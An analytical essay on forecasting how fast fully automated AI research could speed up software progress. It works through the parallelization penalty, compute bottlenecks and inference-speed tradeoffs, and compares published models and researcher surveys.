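θ can be estimated by dividing the logarithm of the increase in cost per token by the logarithm of the increase in speed, then adding 1. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models these costs from chip specifications. If chips could exchange data without delay, a company could make a language model four times as fast by spreading it over eight times as many chips. The cost per token would only double, which gives a θ of 1.5.

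Real chips do worse at high speeds. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut total output per chip from about 5,900 to 200, which gives a θ of 2.4.

Prices give a rougher guide, since they include profit. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran 2.5 times as fast for up to six times the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, the same speedup only doubled the price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*.

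| Evidence | Increase in speed | Increase in cost or price per token | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, if chips exchanged data without delay | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.8 fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.8 |
| SemiAnalysis, measured | 10 times | 30 times | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times | 3.0 |

These values lie on both sides of 2, the break-even point for a λ of 0.5. But a single θ is only an approximation, because speed gets more expensive as a model approaches the maximum its chips allow. The main obstacle is the fixed delay each time chips exchange data. Erdil puts this at about 6.8 microseconds at best. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Erdil's model, gives 30 microseconds for another common method, even to combine a single byte. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would spend 2.7 milliseconds per token on the shorter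 delay alone. If it produced one token at a time, it could not exceed about 370 tokens per second, however many chips it had.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, Erdil calculates a maximum speed of 122 tokens per second on H100s, only twice the speed he considers efficient for ordinary customers. So a company should compare 1/λ with the θ for the next increase in speed rather than the average θ over the whole range. At a λ of 0.5, it should keep buying speed until doubling the speed again would double the cost per token.

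Ordinary customers seem to value speed more than this. Erdil best matched the speeds on the market by assuming that a token's value rises with the cube of its speed. A research company would make the same choices if its λ were 0.25. This is weak evidence about research, because many customers pay for speed just to avoid waiting for an answer.

Better software can reduce the total output lost by running a model faster. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that keeps a model running on the chips continuously instead of launching thousands of small operations. It reached 340 tokens per second for a single user. A conventional system reached only 154 but produced about 50 per cent more total output per chip. The implied θ is 1.5, although the two systems used different chips and numerical precision.

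Special hardware increases speed further. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, and *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) announced that they run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. A company can switch ordinary GPUs between running faster copies and running more copies within hours, but it has to decide how many of these special chips to buy long before it knows what mix of the two its research will need.

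The tradeoff between speed and number of copies also depends on how long each agent's history is. In most of the models Erdil examined, the chips have to read each copy's own history from memory for every token. With long histories, this takes up most of the time, and larger batches no longer save much. Slowing the copies down then frees little capacity, so θ is closer to 1 and speeding them up takes less capacity than the measurements above suggest. This probably applies to research agents, since the median input in SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents was 140,000 tokens.

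Waiting for experiments pushes the other way. If f is the share of its time that a copy spends thinking, and other copies can use the chips while it waits, the break-even θ is

1 + f × (1 − λ)/λ

which equals 1/λ when a copy never waits. In the 35-day example, thinking and waiting take equal time at four times human speed, so with λ at 0.5 the break-even θ there is 1.5 instead of 2. At 30 times human speed it is only 1.1, and the company would do better with slower copies and more of them.

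When copies spend little time waiting, a heavy parallelization penalty makes the ability to run fewer, faster copies more valuable. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable but only four times as fast. Leaving capability aside, effective labour rises 252-fold if λ is 0.6 and 63-fold if it is 0.4. Suppose θ is 2 and the company can instead run ten times as many copies at 40 times the speed. This would be better if λ is 0.4, because effective labour would rise 100-fold instead of 63-fold, but worse if λ is 0.6, because it would rise 159-fold instead of 252-fold. A forecast that lowers λ but holds speed fixed therefore overstates the loss of effective labour, provided the hardware can run the copies that fast.

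## Calculating the speed-up when experiment compute is fixed

Under Forethought's assumptions, a company that replaced each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress about 15-fold with no extra chips for experiments. Values of λ from 0.2 to 0.75 give speed-ups between 8-fold and 20-fold. The assumption about experiment compute matters more. If a shortage of chips caps progress, the same copies might raise the pace only fourfold, and λ would make little difference.

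### Telling a compute shortage from a parallelization penalty

Suppose a company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same experiment compute, and its rate of progress doubles. Someone who knew only these two facts would calculate a λ of 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. But a λ of 0.6 with a labour share of 0.5 also gives a doubling, since the exponent on the number of copies is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In that case, progress rose less than tenfold partly because the copies duplicated some of each other's work and partly because each had a tenth as much compute for experiments.

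Using the 0.3 in a formula that already contains α penalises labour twice for the same shortage of chips. The exponent on copies drops to 0.15, so the formula predicts that ten times as many copies would raise the pace by only 41 per cent, when the company has just doubled its pace with that same increase.

Keeping λ at 0.3 and leaving out α isn't safe either, because it fits this example but overstates the speed-up once the copies also become faster. With 30 times as many copies, each 30 times as fast, s × N^λ is 83, which leaves out the time the fast copies spend waiting for chips. The formula with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6 gives 15.

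A company can tell the two losses apart by giving a team more chips without adding researchers. If the team's progress hardly changes, a shortage of chips wasn't limiting it.

### The 15-fold calculation

With experiment compute fixed, and before better software has changed anything else, the formula from the first section reduces to

speed-up = (s × N^λ)^α = s^α × N^(λα)

where N is now the number of copies per original researcher. With Davidson and Houlden's values (s and N at 30, α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6), this is 30^0.5 × 30^0.3, or 5.5 × 2.8, which is about 15.

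The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ. In the last column, the entire 900-fold increase comes from copies that work at human speed.

| λ | 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 900 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.75 multiplies the speed-up by 2.5 for the fast copies and by 6.5 for the slow ones. The fast copies get a factor of 5.5 from speed alone, whatever λ is. When λ is 0.2, 900 slow copies of each researcher achieve no more than the original staff would working four times as fast.

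An error of 0.1 in λ changes the calculated speed-up by a factor of N^(0.1α). With α at 0.5, this is 19 per cent for a 30-fold increase in copies, 41 per cent for a 900-fold increase, and a factor of two for a millionfold increase. Precision in λ therefore matters most in forecasts where the labour share is high and most of the growth comes from copies running at roughly human speed. A rough value is enough for a forecaster who expects a small number of very fast copies.

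An error in α usually changes the result more than an error in λ, because α applies to speed as well as to the number of copies. Raising α from 0.5 to Greenblatt's 0.55 increases the result from 15 to 20, about as much as raising λ from 0.6 to 0.75. Lowering α to 0.35 reduces the result to 6.7.

The calculation also assumes that the company runs its AI researchers on chips it wasn't using for experiments. If it took half of its experiment chips for this purpose, the 15-fold speed-up would shrink to about 11. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed speed per copy, the formula implies that the company should use a share of

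λα / (λα + 1 − α)

to run copies. With α at 0.5, that is 38 per cent if λ is 0.6 and 17 per cent if λ is 0.2. A heavier penalty is thus a reason to run fewer researchers and give each one more chips.

### When compute sets a ceiling

The formula so far is a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies labour and compute together. It puts no ceiling on the speed-up, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With α at 0.5, four times the labour exactly offsets losing three-quarters of the compute.

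Whether this is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company would change its ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by 1 per cent. In a Cobb–Douglas function the elasticity is 1. If it is lower, labour is a poor replacement for compute, and the speed-up from extra labour has a limit. A common formula for this case, with compute fixed, is

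speed-up = (α × L^ρ + 1 − α)^(1/ρ)

where L is the growth in effective labour (s × N^λ), α is the labour share before the expansion, and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The speed-up then approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ), however many copies the company runs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses Epoch AI's argument that such a ceiling could stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, uses a milder ρ of about −0.155 (an elasticity of 0.87). The next table applies both values to the 30 fast copies, with α at 0.5.

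| λ | Elasticity 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | Elasticity 0.87 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited labour | no limit | 87 | 5.7 |

At an elasticity of 0.7, λ makes very little difference because even a heavily penalised workforce achieves most of the maximum speed-up. A forecaster who believes in a hard compute limit should therefore put more effort into estimating that limit than into estimating λ.

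Epoch AI conceded that it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Estimates from manufacturing may not apply, because a researcher who is short of chips can often run a smaller experiment or stop a bad one early, whereas a factory worker can do little without a complete machine. Critics of the low value also argue that if the elasticity were 0.7, AI companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but that share hasn't shrunk.

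One reply is that a company needs more compute every year just to run the same number of experiments at the scale of its leading models. Davidson and Houlden make the related point that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and that rising compute hasn't increased how many of these a company can run. If so, the number of useful experiments per researcher may have changed much less than the growth in chips suggests, and past experience can't rule out a ceiling.

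METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, defends the Cobb–Douglas form. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model didn't use this form. Lifland answered that it would allow infinite compute to produce infinite progress with a fixed amount of labour, which he found implausible. Kwa didn't find this so implausible, and added that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice of form has little effect.

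The second point doesn't apply to Forethought's example, where effective labour rises 231-fold while compute stays fixed. Even for a 100-fold rise in labour, Cobb–Douglas gives a speed-up of 10 and the AI Futures Model's elasticity gives 6.7. An elasticity a little below 1 seems the most plausible, because some large tests have no substitute but many smaller ones do. 15 would then be an optimistic estimate for the 30 fast copies, even if λ is exactly right.

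### The values forecasters use

Published values of λ range from 0.4 to 0.75 in most AI forecasts, but they apply to different things.

| Forecaster or model | Value | What it applies to | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | all research effort on software and chips | best guess; the estimates it cites are much lower |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | copies only in the 15-fold calculation; labour and compute together in the simulation | no good evidence known to them |
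| AI Futures Model | about 0.5 | coding labour, counted as an equivalent number of engineers | developers' estimate |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 0.75 | research effort in the whole economy | borrowed from Bloom, who assumed it |
| Greenblatt | 0.55 | researchers added to a company of today's size | intuition |
| METR | 0.10–0.35 | labour, with the effect of scarce compute already included | educated guesses |

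The 0.7 value is mainly of historical interest, because Davidson has used 0.6 since 2025. Both values also rest on the same evidence. Davidson and Houlden refer readers to the documentation of the 2023 model for evidence on λ.

Greenblatt's figure comes from an online discussion with another forecaster, who had lowered their median to 0.4 and mentioned that the economist Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt objected that a λ of 0.2 would make 1,000 researchers only as good as one researcher working four times as fast. His median for adding researchers to a present-day company was 0.55, though he thought 0.4 was also plausible. He suspected that they were discussing different quantities, because the other forecaster's 0.4 might include the effect of scarce compute.

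If he was right, the forecaster with the lower number could even be the one who expects the lighter parallelization penalty, because dividing 0.4 by Greenblatt's labour share of 0.55 gives a λ of 0.73.

The AI Futures Model separates the two effects most carefully. It raises coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times as much. It then combines the two with the elasticity of 0.87 and multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Neither exponent applies to taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort. A λ of 0.5 is therefore a milder assumption here, where it applies only to coding labour, than it would be if it applied to all research labour.

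The model's developers revised it in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a new simulation of the time needed to train each new model and higher estimates for research taste, but no change to λ. One developer has agreed that the model would ideally use different penalties for human and AI labour. The update gives one developer's median estimate of the current boost to coding from AI, about twofold, and describes it as a speed-up, but the developers had earlier defined this boost as equivalent to having more engineers. If that definition still holds, the twofold boost makes coding only 1.4 times as fast when λ is 0.5.

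In METR's figures, Kwa gives labour between 12 and 35 per cent of the total weight on labour and compute, with the two exponents adding up to between 0.8 and 1. His labour exponent already includes diminishing returns to parallel work, so it corresponds to λα rather than a low α. Multiplying it by λ again would count those diminishing returns twice, which is the mistake described at the start of this section.

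On this common scale, the forecasts are closer than they appear in the table. λα is 0.30 for Davidson and Houlden (0.6 × 0.5) and for Greenblatt (0.55 × 0.55), and Kwa's range includes this value. Thirty times as many copies would multiply the pace by 2.8 at an exponent of 0.30, and by 1.4 to 3.3 over Kwa's range. The agreement is only weak evidence, since these forecasters read one another's work and Kwa took his values partly from other models.

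### What AI researchers expect

Another way to check the 15-fold figure is to ask people who do the work. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the same scenario. In that scenario, the company has enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the recent rate.

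The interviewers asked how long it would take to make several years' worth of normal AI progress.

| Researcher | Normal time | Time with the AI copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
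| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

Most of the researchers named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Another worried that the copies would be hard to divide between projects and would create work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code. A more hopeful researcher expected large gains from better coordination. Executives in human companies can take in only so much information, and AI workers could share the same weights.

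Davidson and Houlden summarise the answers as a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress, which they double to get a tenfold speed-up for software. They double it because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, which the copies don't affect. The exact figure under this split is ninefold, because the average of nine for software and one (no speed-up) for compute is five.

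This is below 15 partly because the researchers estimated an average over several years of progress, while the formula gives the speed-up on the first day. Improvements get harder to find over time, and a company that makes ten years of progress in three gets only three years of compute growth. This may be why the fourth researcher's estimate falls from 10 to about 3 as the period gets longer. But the first and fifth researchers' estimates rise, so it can't be the whole explanation.

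The lowest answers also conflict with the formula's labour share. An overall speed-up of 1.5 means that software progress doubles. With α at 0.5, the extra speed alone multiplies software progress by 5.5, so no λ above zero can produce only a doubling. The first researcher evidently expected compute to limit progress much more than an α of 0.5 implies.

The interviewers also asked about separate benefits, such as experiments without bugs or better use of chips. Multiplying those answers gives a larger overall speed-up of 14, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 28 for software. This figure is less reliable because the benefits overlap (a company can't avoid the same wasted experiment twice) and most of the answers described only the experimental part of a project. The third researcher's lowest answers for four benefits multiply to 400, against a direct estimate of 20. The fifth researcher's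 answers multiply to only about 1.5, half of that person's lowest direct estimate.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates the speed-up from how much researchers would slow down with less compute. If researchers think 30 times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60 per cent of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute. Research would therefore go about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22).

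They then multiplied by three to account for having 30 times as many researchers, which gives 21. The factor of three is a guess based on what extra researchers could usefully do while chips are scarce, such as watching experiments and stopping them early, checking designs for errors, and working on theory that needs few experiments.

The difference between 21 and 15 comes almost entirely from the labour share. A sevenfold gain from speed implies an α of 0.57, because 30^0.57 is 7. A threefold gain from the copies then implies a λ of 0.56, slightly below Forethought's 0.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90 per cent range for the copies' contribution is 1.5 to 6, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.2 and 0.9. Their separate guess for λ is therefore close to the other evidence, with the same wide uncertainty.

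The figure of 21 depends on the adjusted answer, not the poll's median. Davidson and Houlden describe the figure as based on researchers who expected to be 40 per cent slower, but the calculation uses 60 per cent. With the poll's median, the result would be about 42.

The poll also asked about having ten times as much compute, and the median respondent expected to work only 1.18 times as fast. In a larger Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median was between 1.2 and 2 times. A Cobb–Douglas function that puts researchers at 40 per cent of their speed with a tenth of the compute predicts they would work 2.5 times as fast with ten times as much. Losing compute therefore seems to slow researchers more than gaining it speeds them up. This could be because the elasticity is below 1, or because respondents imagined having no time to adapt, which was also the problem with SlowCorp.

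The median answers in the small poll fit an elasticity of about 0.64, even lower than in manufacturing, but they also imply that compute has a starting weight of only 0.12. With these values and a λ of 0.6, the 30 fast copies would speed up progress 24-fold. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but they show that a low elasticity doesn't guarantee a low ceiling on the speed-up, because the share of research that depends on compute at the start matters just as much.

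Kokotajlo and Lifland went on to estimate the effect of copies as good as the best human researchers. They multiplied by 2.5 for ability and then by a factor between 0.25 and 0.95 because copies of one AI system would share the same blind spots. The result was about 26, and they settled on 25. (They also added up individual benefits and got 417, but rejected it as too high. Davidson and Houlden's comparison includes the 417 without mentioning this.)

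The loss from shared blind spots belongs in λ. At the middle of the range, this loss roughly halves the result, reducing the contribution of the 30-fold increase in copies from three to about 1.5, and λ from 0.56 to 0.2. Forethought's scenario avoids most of the loss by copying every member of a varied staff. λ would have to be lower than 0.6 for a company that ran 30 times as many copies of a single model, unless it found a way to make them differ.

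After comparing these methods, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. They went below most of the estimates because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easier improvements before full automation. With α at 0.5, varying λ only moves the speed-up between 5.5 and 30, so the lower part of their range has to come from other uncertainties, such as a harder compute limit. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a λ of 0.22 from the median of 8.

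### A sensitivity test on Davidson's model

Forecasts of when AI will automate all work have been less sensitive to λ than these speed-ups might suggest. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* lowered λ in Davidson's model from 0.7 to 0.1 and left everything else unchanged. With Davidson's best-guess settings, this moved the date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. A reader who repeated the test with aggressive settings, which gave 2027 at a λ of 0.7, found a delay of two years. The reviewer reported a longer delay with conservative settings.

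The reviewer chose such a low value because Besiroglu's 2020 study of machine learning, which Davidson's documentation cites, estimated λ to be between 0.02 and 0.13. The reviewer also argued that competing companies and countries duplicate each other's work, and that inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects. The reader replied that many industries have these problems. These problems are also reasons to expect a low exponent across the industry, but they give little reason to expect one for copies working together inside one company.

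At a λ of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in researchers only doubles the pace, compared with a 126-fold increase at 0.7. A delay of five years is small by comparison. Much of the progress in Davidson's model comes from companies spending more on computing power, which the penalty doesn't reduce. Research labour also grows most towards the end of the period. The test therefore measures λ's effect during the approach to full automation, when that effect is weakest.

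Changing λ alone probably exaggerates even this delay, because a model with a much lower λ also needs a lower β to match past progress. Davidson and Houlden handle this better in their simulations by drawing λα and the returns to research, λα/β, separately, so a low draw for λα also lowers β. Their range for λα is 0.15 to 0.6. If α is 0.5, a λα of 0.6 implies a λ of 1.2, which would be a bonus for working in parallel, so anyone who reuses the range with α fixed at 0.5 would need to cap λα at 0.5.

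## Following the penalty through self-reinforcing progress

Better AI software lets a company run more copies on the same chips, and those copies can then improve the software further. λ can determine whether this loop speeds up or fades, but only if AI copies work together noticeably better or worse than human researchers have. Ordinary uncertainty about λ matters much less, because past growth gives a rough estimate of the ratio of λ to β. A limit on how many copies can work together usefully could also end the acceleration, though it would matter less if most of the gains come from smarter copies.

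### How the loop works

Davidson and Houlden simulate a company whose AI systems do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips. Because they measure software in equivalent copies, research labour grows in proportion to A, the level of software. With experiment compute fixed, the formula from the first section then reduces to

pace of progress = constant × A^(λα − β)

The λα in the exponent is the gain from having more research labour, and β is the loss from harder problems. Davidson and Houlden write the two as

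p = λα and r = λα/β

Here p measures the gain from doubling the copies overnight, and r compares that gain with the rising difficulty of research. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^(λα − β), so it multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give a p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes 3.4 per cent less time than the one before. They assume that software, measured in their unit, has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation at first makes this eight times as fast. The first doubling therefore takes 11.4 days and the second 11.0 days.

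### What stays fixed when λ changes

Suppose a forecaster is confident that r is 1.2, because past growth suggests that value, but is unsure about λ. Changing λ then changes p but not r, so it affects only how quickly progress accelerates, not whether it does.

| p | λ if α is 0.5 | Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 40 | 11 months |
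| 0.3 | 0.6 | 20 | 5.5 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 10 | 2.8 months |

Another forecaster might be confident that β is 0.25 and α is 0.5. For this forecaster, λ also changes r, and small differences matter a great deal.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% longer | halves after about 7 doublings |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.5% longer | halves after 20 doublings |
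| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | constant |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | doubles after 20 doublings |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 8% shorter | doubles after 8 doublings |

The break-even value of λ is β/α, which here is 0.5, the same as the starting value suggested by the national data. The match is mostly a coincidence, because nobody measured the β of 0.25. It is the value that makes r equal to 1.2 when λ is 0.6. If the true λ were 0.5, the same evidence on r would give a β of 0.21.

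Which table to use depends on why the forecaster is changing λ. If it's because nobody knows how heavy the penalty has been for human researchers, r should stay fixed, since a different λ needs a different β to match the same history. β should stay fixed if the forecaster thinks AI copies will have a heavier or lighter penalty than people did. The difficulty of the remaining problems doesn't depend on who is working on them, so the full change in λ carries through to r.

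### Drawing r and p separately

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently. They draw r directly because their best evidence is about r, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. They argue that a high draw for λα should therefore imply a high β. This is their reply to the possible objection that it would make more sense to draw λα and β, since those are more basic.

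This is a good argument as far as the past is concerned. It gets weaker once one sees how they reach 1.2.

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers (Epoch AI) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
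| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Software gets nearer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

Only the 1.4 is an estimate from data on researchers and results, and it comes from one field. Epoch AI's values for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs. The other steps rely a good deal on judgement. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, returns to the problem of hardware scale. Some breakthroughs, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help only in large models, so automated researchers with small experiment budgets might miss them.

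None of the steps adjusts for a difference between human and AI teams. The 1.4 describes people, with whatever λ people have. A forecaster could correct for this with

r for AI copies = r from history × (λ for AI copies / λ for people)

With a historical estimate of r = 1.2, progress doesn't accelerate if λ for AI copies is more than a sixth below λ for people. Knowing the ratio of the two is therefore more useful to a forecaster than knowing either value. The earlier evidence doesn't settle whether this ratio is above or below 1. Copies need no onboarding and don't get less able as their number grows, which would raise it, but they resemble each other more than people do, which would lower it.

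Davidson and Houlden draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58 per cent chance that r starts above 1. If β were instead fixed at 0.25 and the simulation drew only p, from their range of 0.15 to 0.6, the chance would be 63 per cent. Their procedure therefore seems fine for estimating the overall odds of acceleration, but it is unsuitable for finding out how much λ matters, because it rules out any effect of λ on whether progress accelerates.

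Independent draws also allow some odd combinations. At one extreme, a p of 0.15 and an r of 3.6 imply a β of 0.04, which means research barely gets harder. At the other, a p of 0.6 and an r of 0.4 imply a β of 1.5. Davidson and Houlden say a more sophisticated procedure is possible but expect it to change little, because the values themselves are so uncertain.

### What happens when r falls

If r stayed at 1.2, doubling times would shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by assuming that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, beyond which better software is impossible. At their median, the ceiling is 44 doublings away. r then drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and the pace peaks at only 16 per cent above its starting level. The pace therefore never doubles, whereas in the earlier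 table it does so after 20 doublings.

The next table shows the simulation over one year. In every row, r starts at 1.2, the ceiling is 44 doublings and the initial speed-up is eightfold.

| p | Highest pace compared with the start | Software doublings after 4 months | Software doublings after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8% higher | 11 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 16% higher | 12 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 36% higher | 13 | 24 |

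A lighter penalty gives more progress in the first few months but slightly less over the year. In the formula, with r held fixed, a larger p (a lighter penalty) makes both the early acceleration and the later slowdown steeper. The slowdown outweighs the early gain over the year because r is below 1 in most of these doublings.

Twenty-six doublings are about six and a half years of software progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden split AI progress evenly between software and compute, so this is a little over three years of overall AI progress. Across all their draws, the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in ten years is about 20 per cent.

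λ has a larger effect through the initial speed-up. In the 15-fold calculation from the previous section, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the speed-up to 10.8, so every later doubling takes 40 per cent longer. The simulation takes the initial speed-up as a separate input and so leaves out this connection. Someone who reuses the model with a different λ should change the initial speed-up by hand.

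The model does allow for one delay that extra copies can't remove, which is the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. If progress gets twice as fast, training has to take half as long. In a variant of the simulation, the company spends one doubling of software on shortening its training runs each time the pace doubles. With r fixed at 1.2 and p at 0.3, it would need 21 doublings instead of 20 to double its pace, and the overall results hardly change. The variant assumes that software improvements can always shorten training.

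### Trammell's ceiling on usable research effort

In all of these calculations, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't be true of research that AI systems have scaled up enormously. In his model, the research input that counts is whichever of two things is scarcer:

effective research input = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb

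His robot factory example shows why the available effort may not be what limits progress. Engineers have to identify a possible improvement, implement it, test it and use the result to find the next. They will probably need several rounds before the factory makes robots noticeably faster, and hiring more engineers doesn't remove those rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting different engineers test many changes at once. The simulator is parallelization technology because it lets more of the existing engineers do useful work.

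The ceiling can change. Once the factory has better robots and tools, it might be possible to redesign and rebuild it far more quickly.

What happens to the loop depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the conventional result holds.
2. It improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
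3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

If the ceiling already limits research and rises by a factor of 2^b each time software doubles, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(pb − β). Progress therefore accelerates only if b is above 1/r. The table uses a p of 0.3 and keeps r at 1.2.

| b | Rise in usable effort when software doubles | Pace | Trammell's case |
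|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | at least 2 times | doubles after 20 doublings | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | doubles after 50 doublings | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.78 times | constant | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | halves after 10 doublings | – |
| 0 | no rise | halves after 4 doublings | – |

The margin in the middle case is very narrow. If the ceiling rises by 78 per cent instead of 100 per cent with each doubling of software, progress stops accelerating. With r at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, a rise of 21 per cent would be enough to sustain the acceleration. A ceiling is therefore most likely to end the acceleration when r is only slightly above 1, as it is in their median estimate.

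The parallelization penalty can increase gradually instead of imposing a hard ceiling. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's logarithmic formula, λ starts at 0.75 and declines as the number of researchers grows. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ falls below the break-even value of 0.5 before the number of copies doubles.

In its 2025 paper, Forethought asked whether returns to software research are above 1, which it treated as the condition for an explosion. In Trammell's model, returns below 1 still rule out an explosion, but returns above 1 no longer guarantee one. Evidence from past growth that returns are above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. A forecaster would also need to know how much parallelization technology improves for a given amount of investment, which nobody has measured. The version of Trammell's proposed NanoGPT test that adds better coordination tools would be a first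 step toward measuring it.

### Does a one-time jump get around the ceiling?

Trammell thinks the ceiling could jump when machines replace people, because copies may be much easier to coordinate, but he adds that even a large jump is finite.

How long a jump would last is simple to work out. If tools could absorb h times as much effort as a company is using, and copies double whenever software doubles, the copies reach the ceiling after

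log2(h) / (1 − b)

doublings of software. Suppose the jump leaves room for a thousand times as many copies. If b is 0.5, they reach the ceiling after about 20 doublings, or roughly half a year at the median pace. If b is 0, they reach it after ten. If b is 0.9, they need about 100 doublings, more than twice as many as Davidson and Houlden's median limit on software allows, so the ceiling would never matter.

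A thousandfold jump could thus be enough for most of the first year's progress, even if coordination improved rather slowly. A tenfold jump with b = 0.5 would last fewer than seven doublings, or about two and a half months.

### Better tools from better AI

AI researchers could improve the tools for parallel work themselves, for example by building simulators, splitting up codebases and writing better systems for assigning tasks. Anthropic's agent teams are already a product of the company's own research.

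Trammell agrees that the ceiling will rise, but he points out that raising it is a research problem too. Improving a coordination system also takes rounds of trial and error, and only so many researchers can usefully work on it at once. His view that parallelization technology has usually kept up with workforce growth is mildly reassuring, but workforces then grew by only a few per cent a year, so the technology didn't have to improve quickly.

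Davidson and Houlden expect some gain here because AI systems might coordinate by exchanging lists of numbers that represent their internal states, whereas people have to use language, which is slow and imperfect. They guess that this would make AI 3 to 10 times more efficient at learning, as one of several improvements over the human brain. The guess is about what large teams could achieve, not how many copies could work together, so it doesn't give a value for b.

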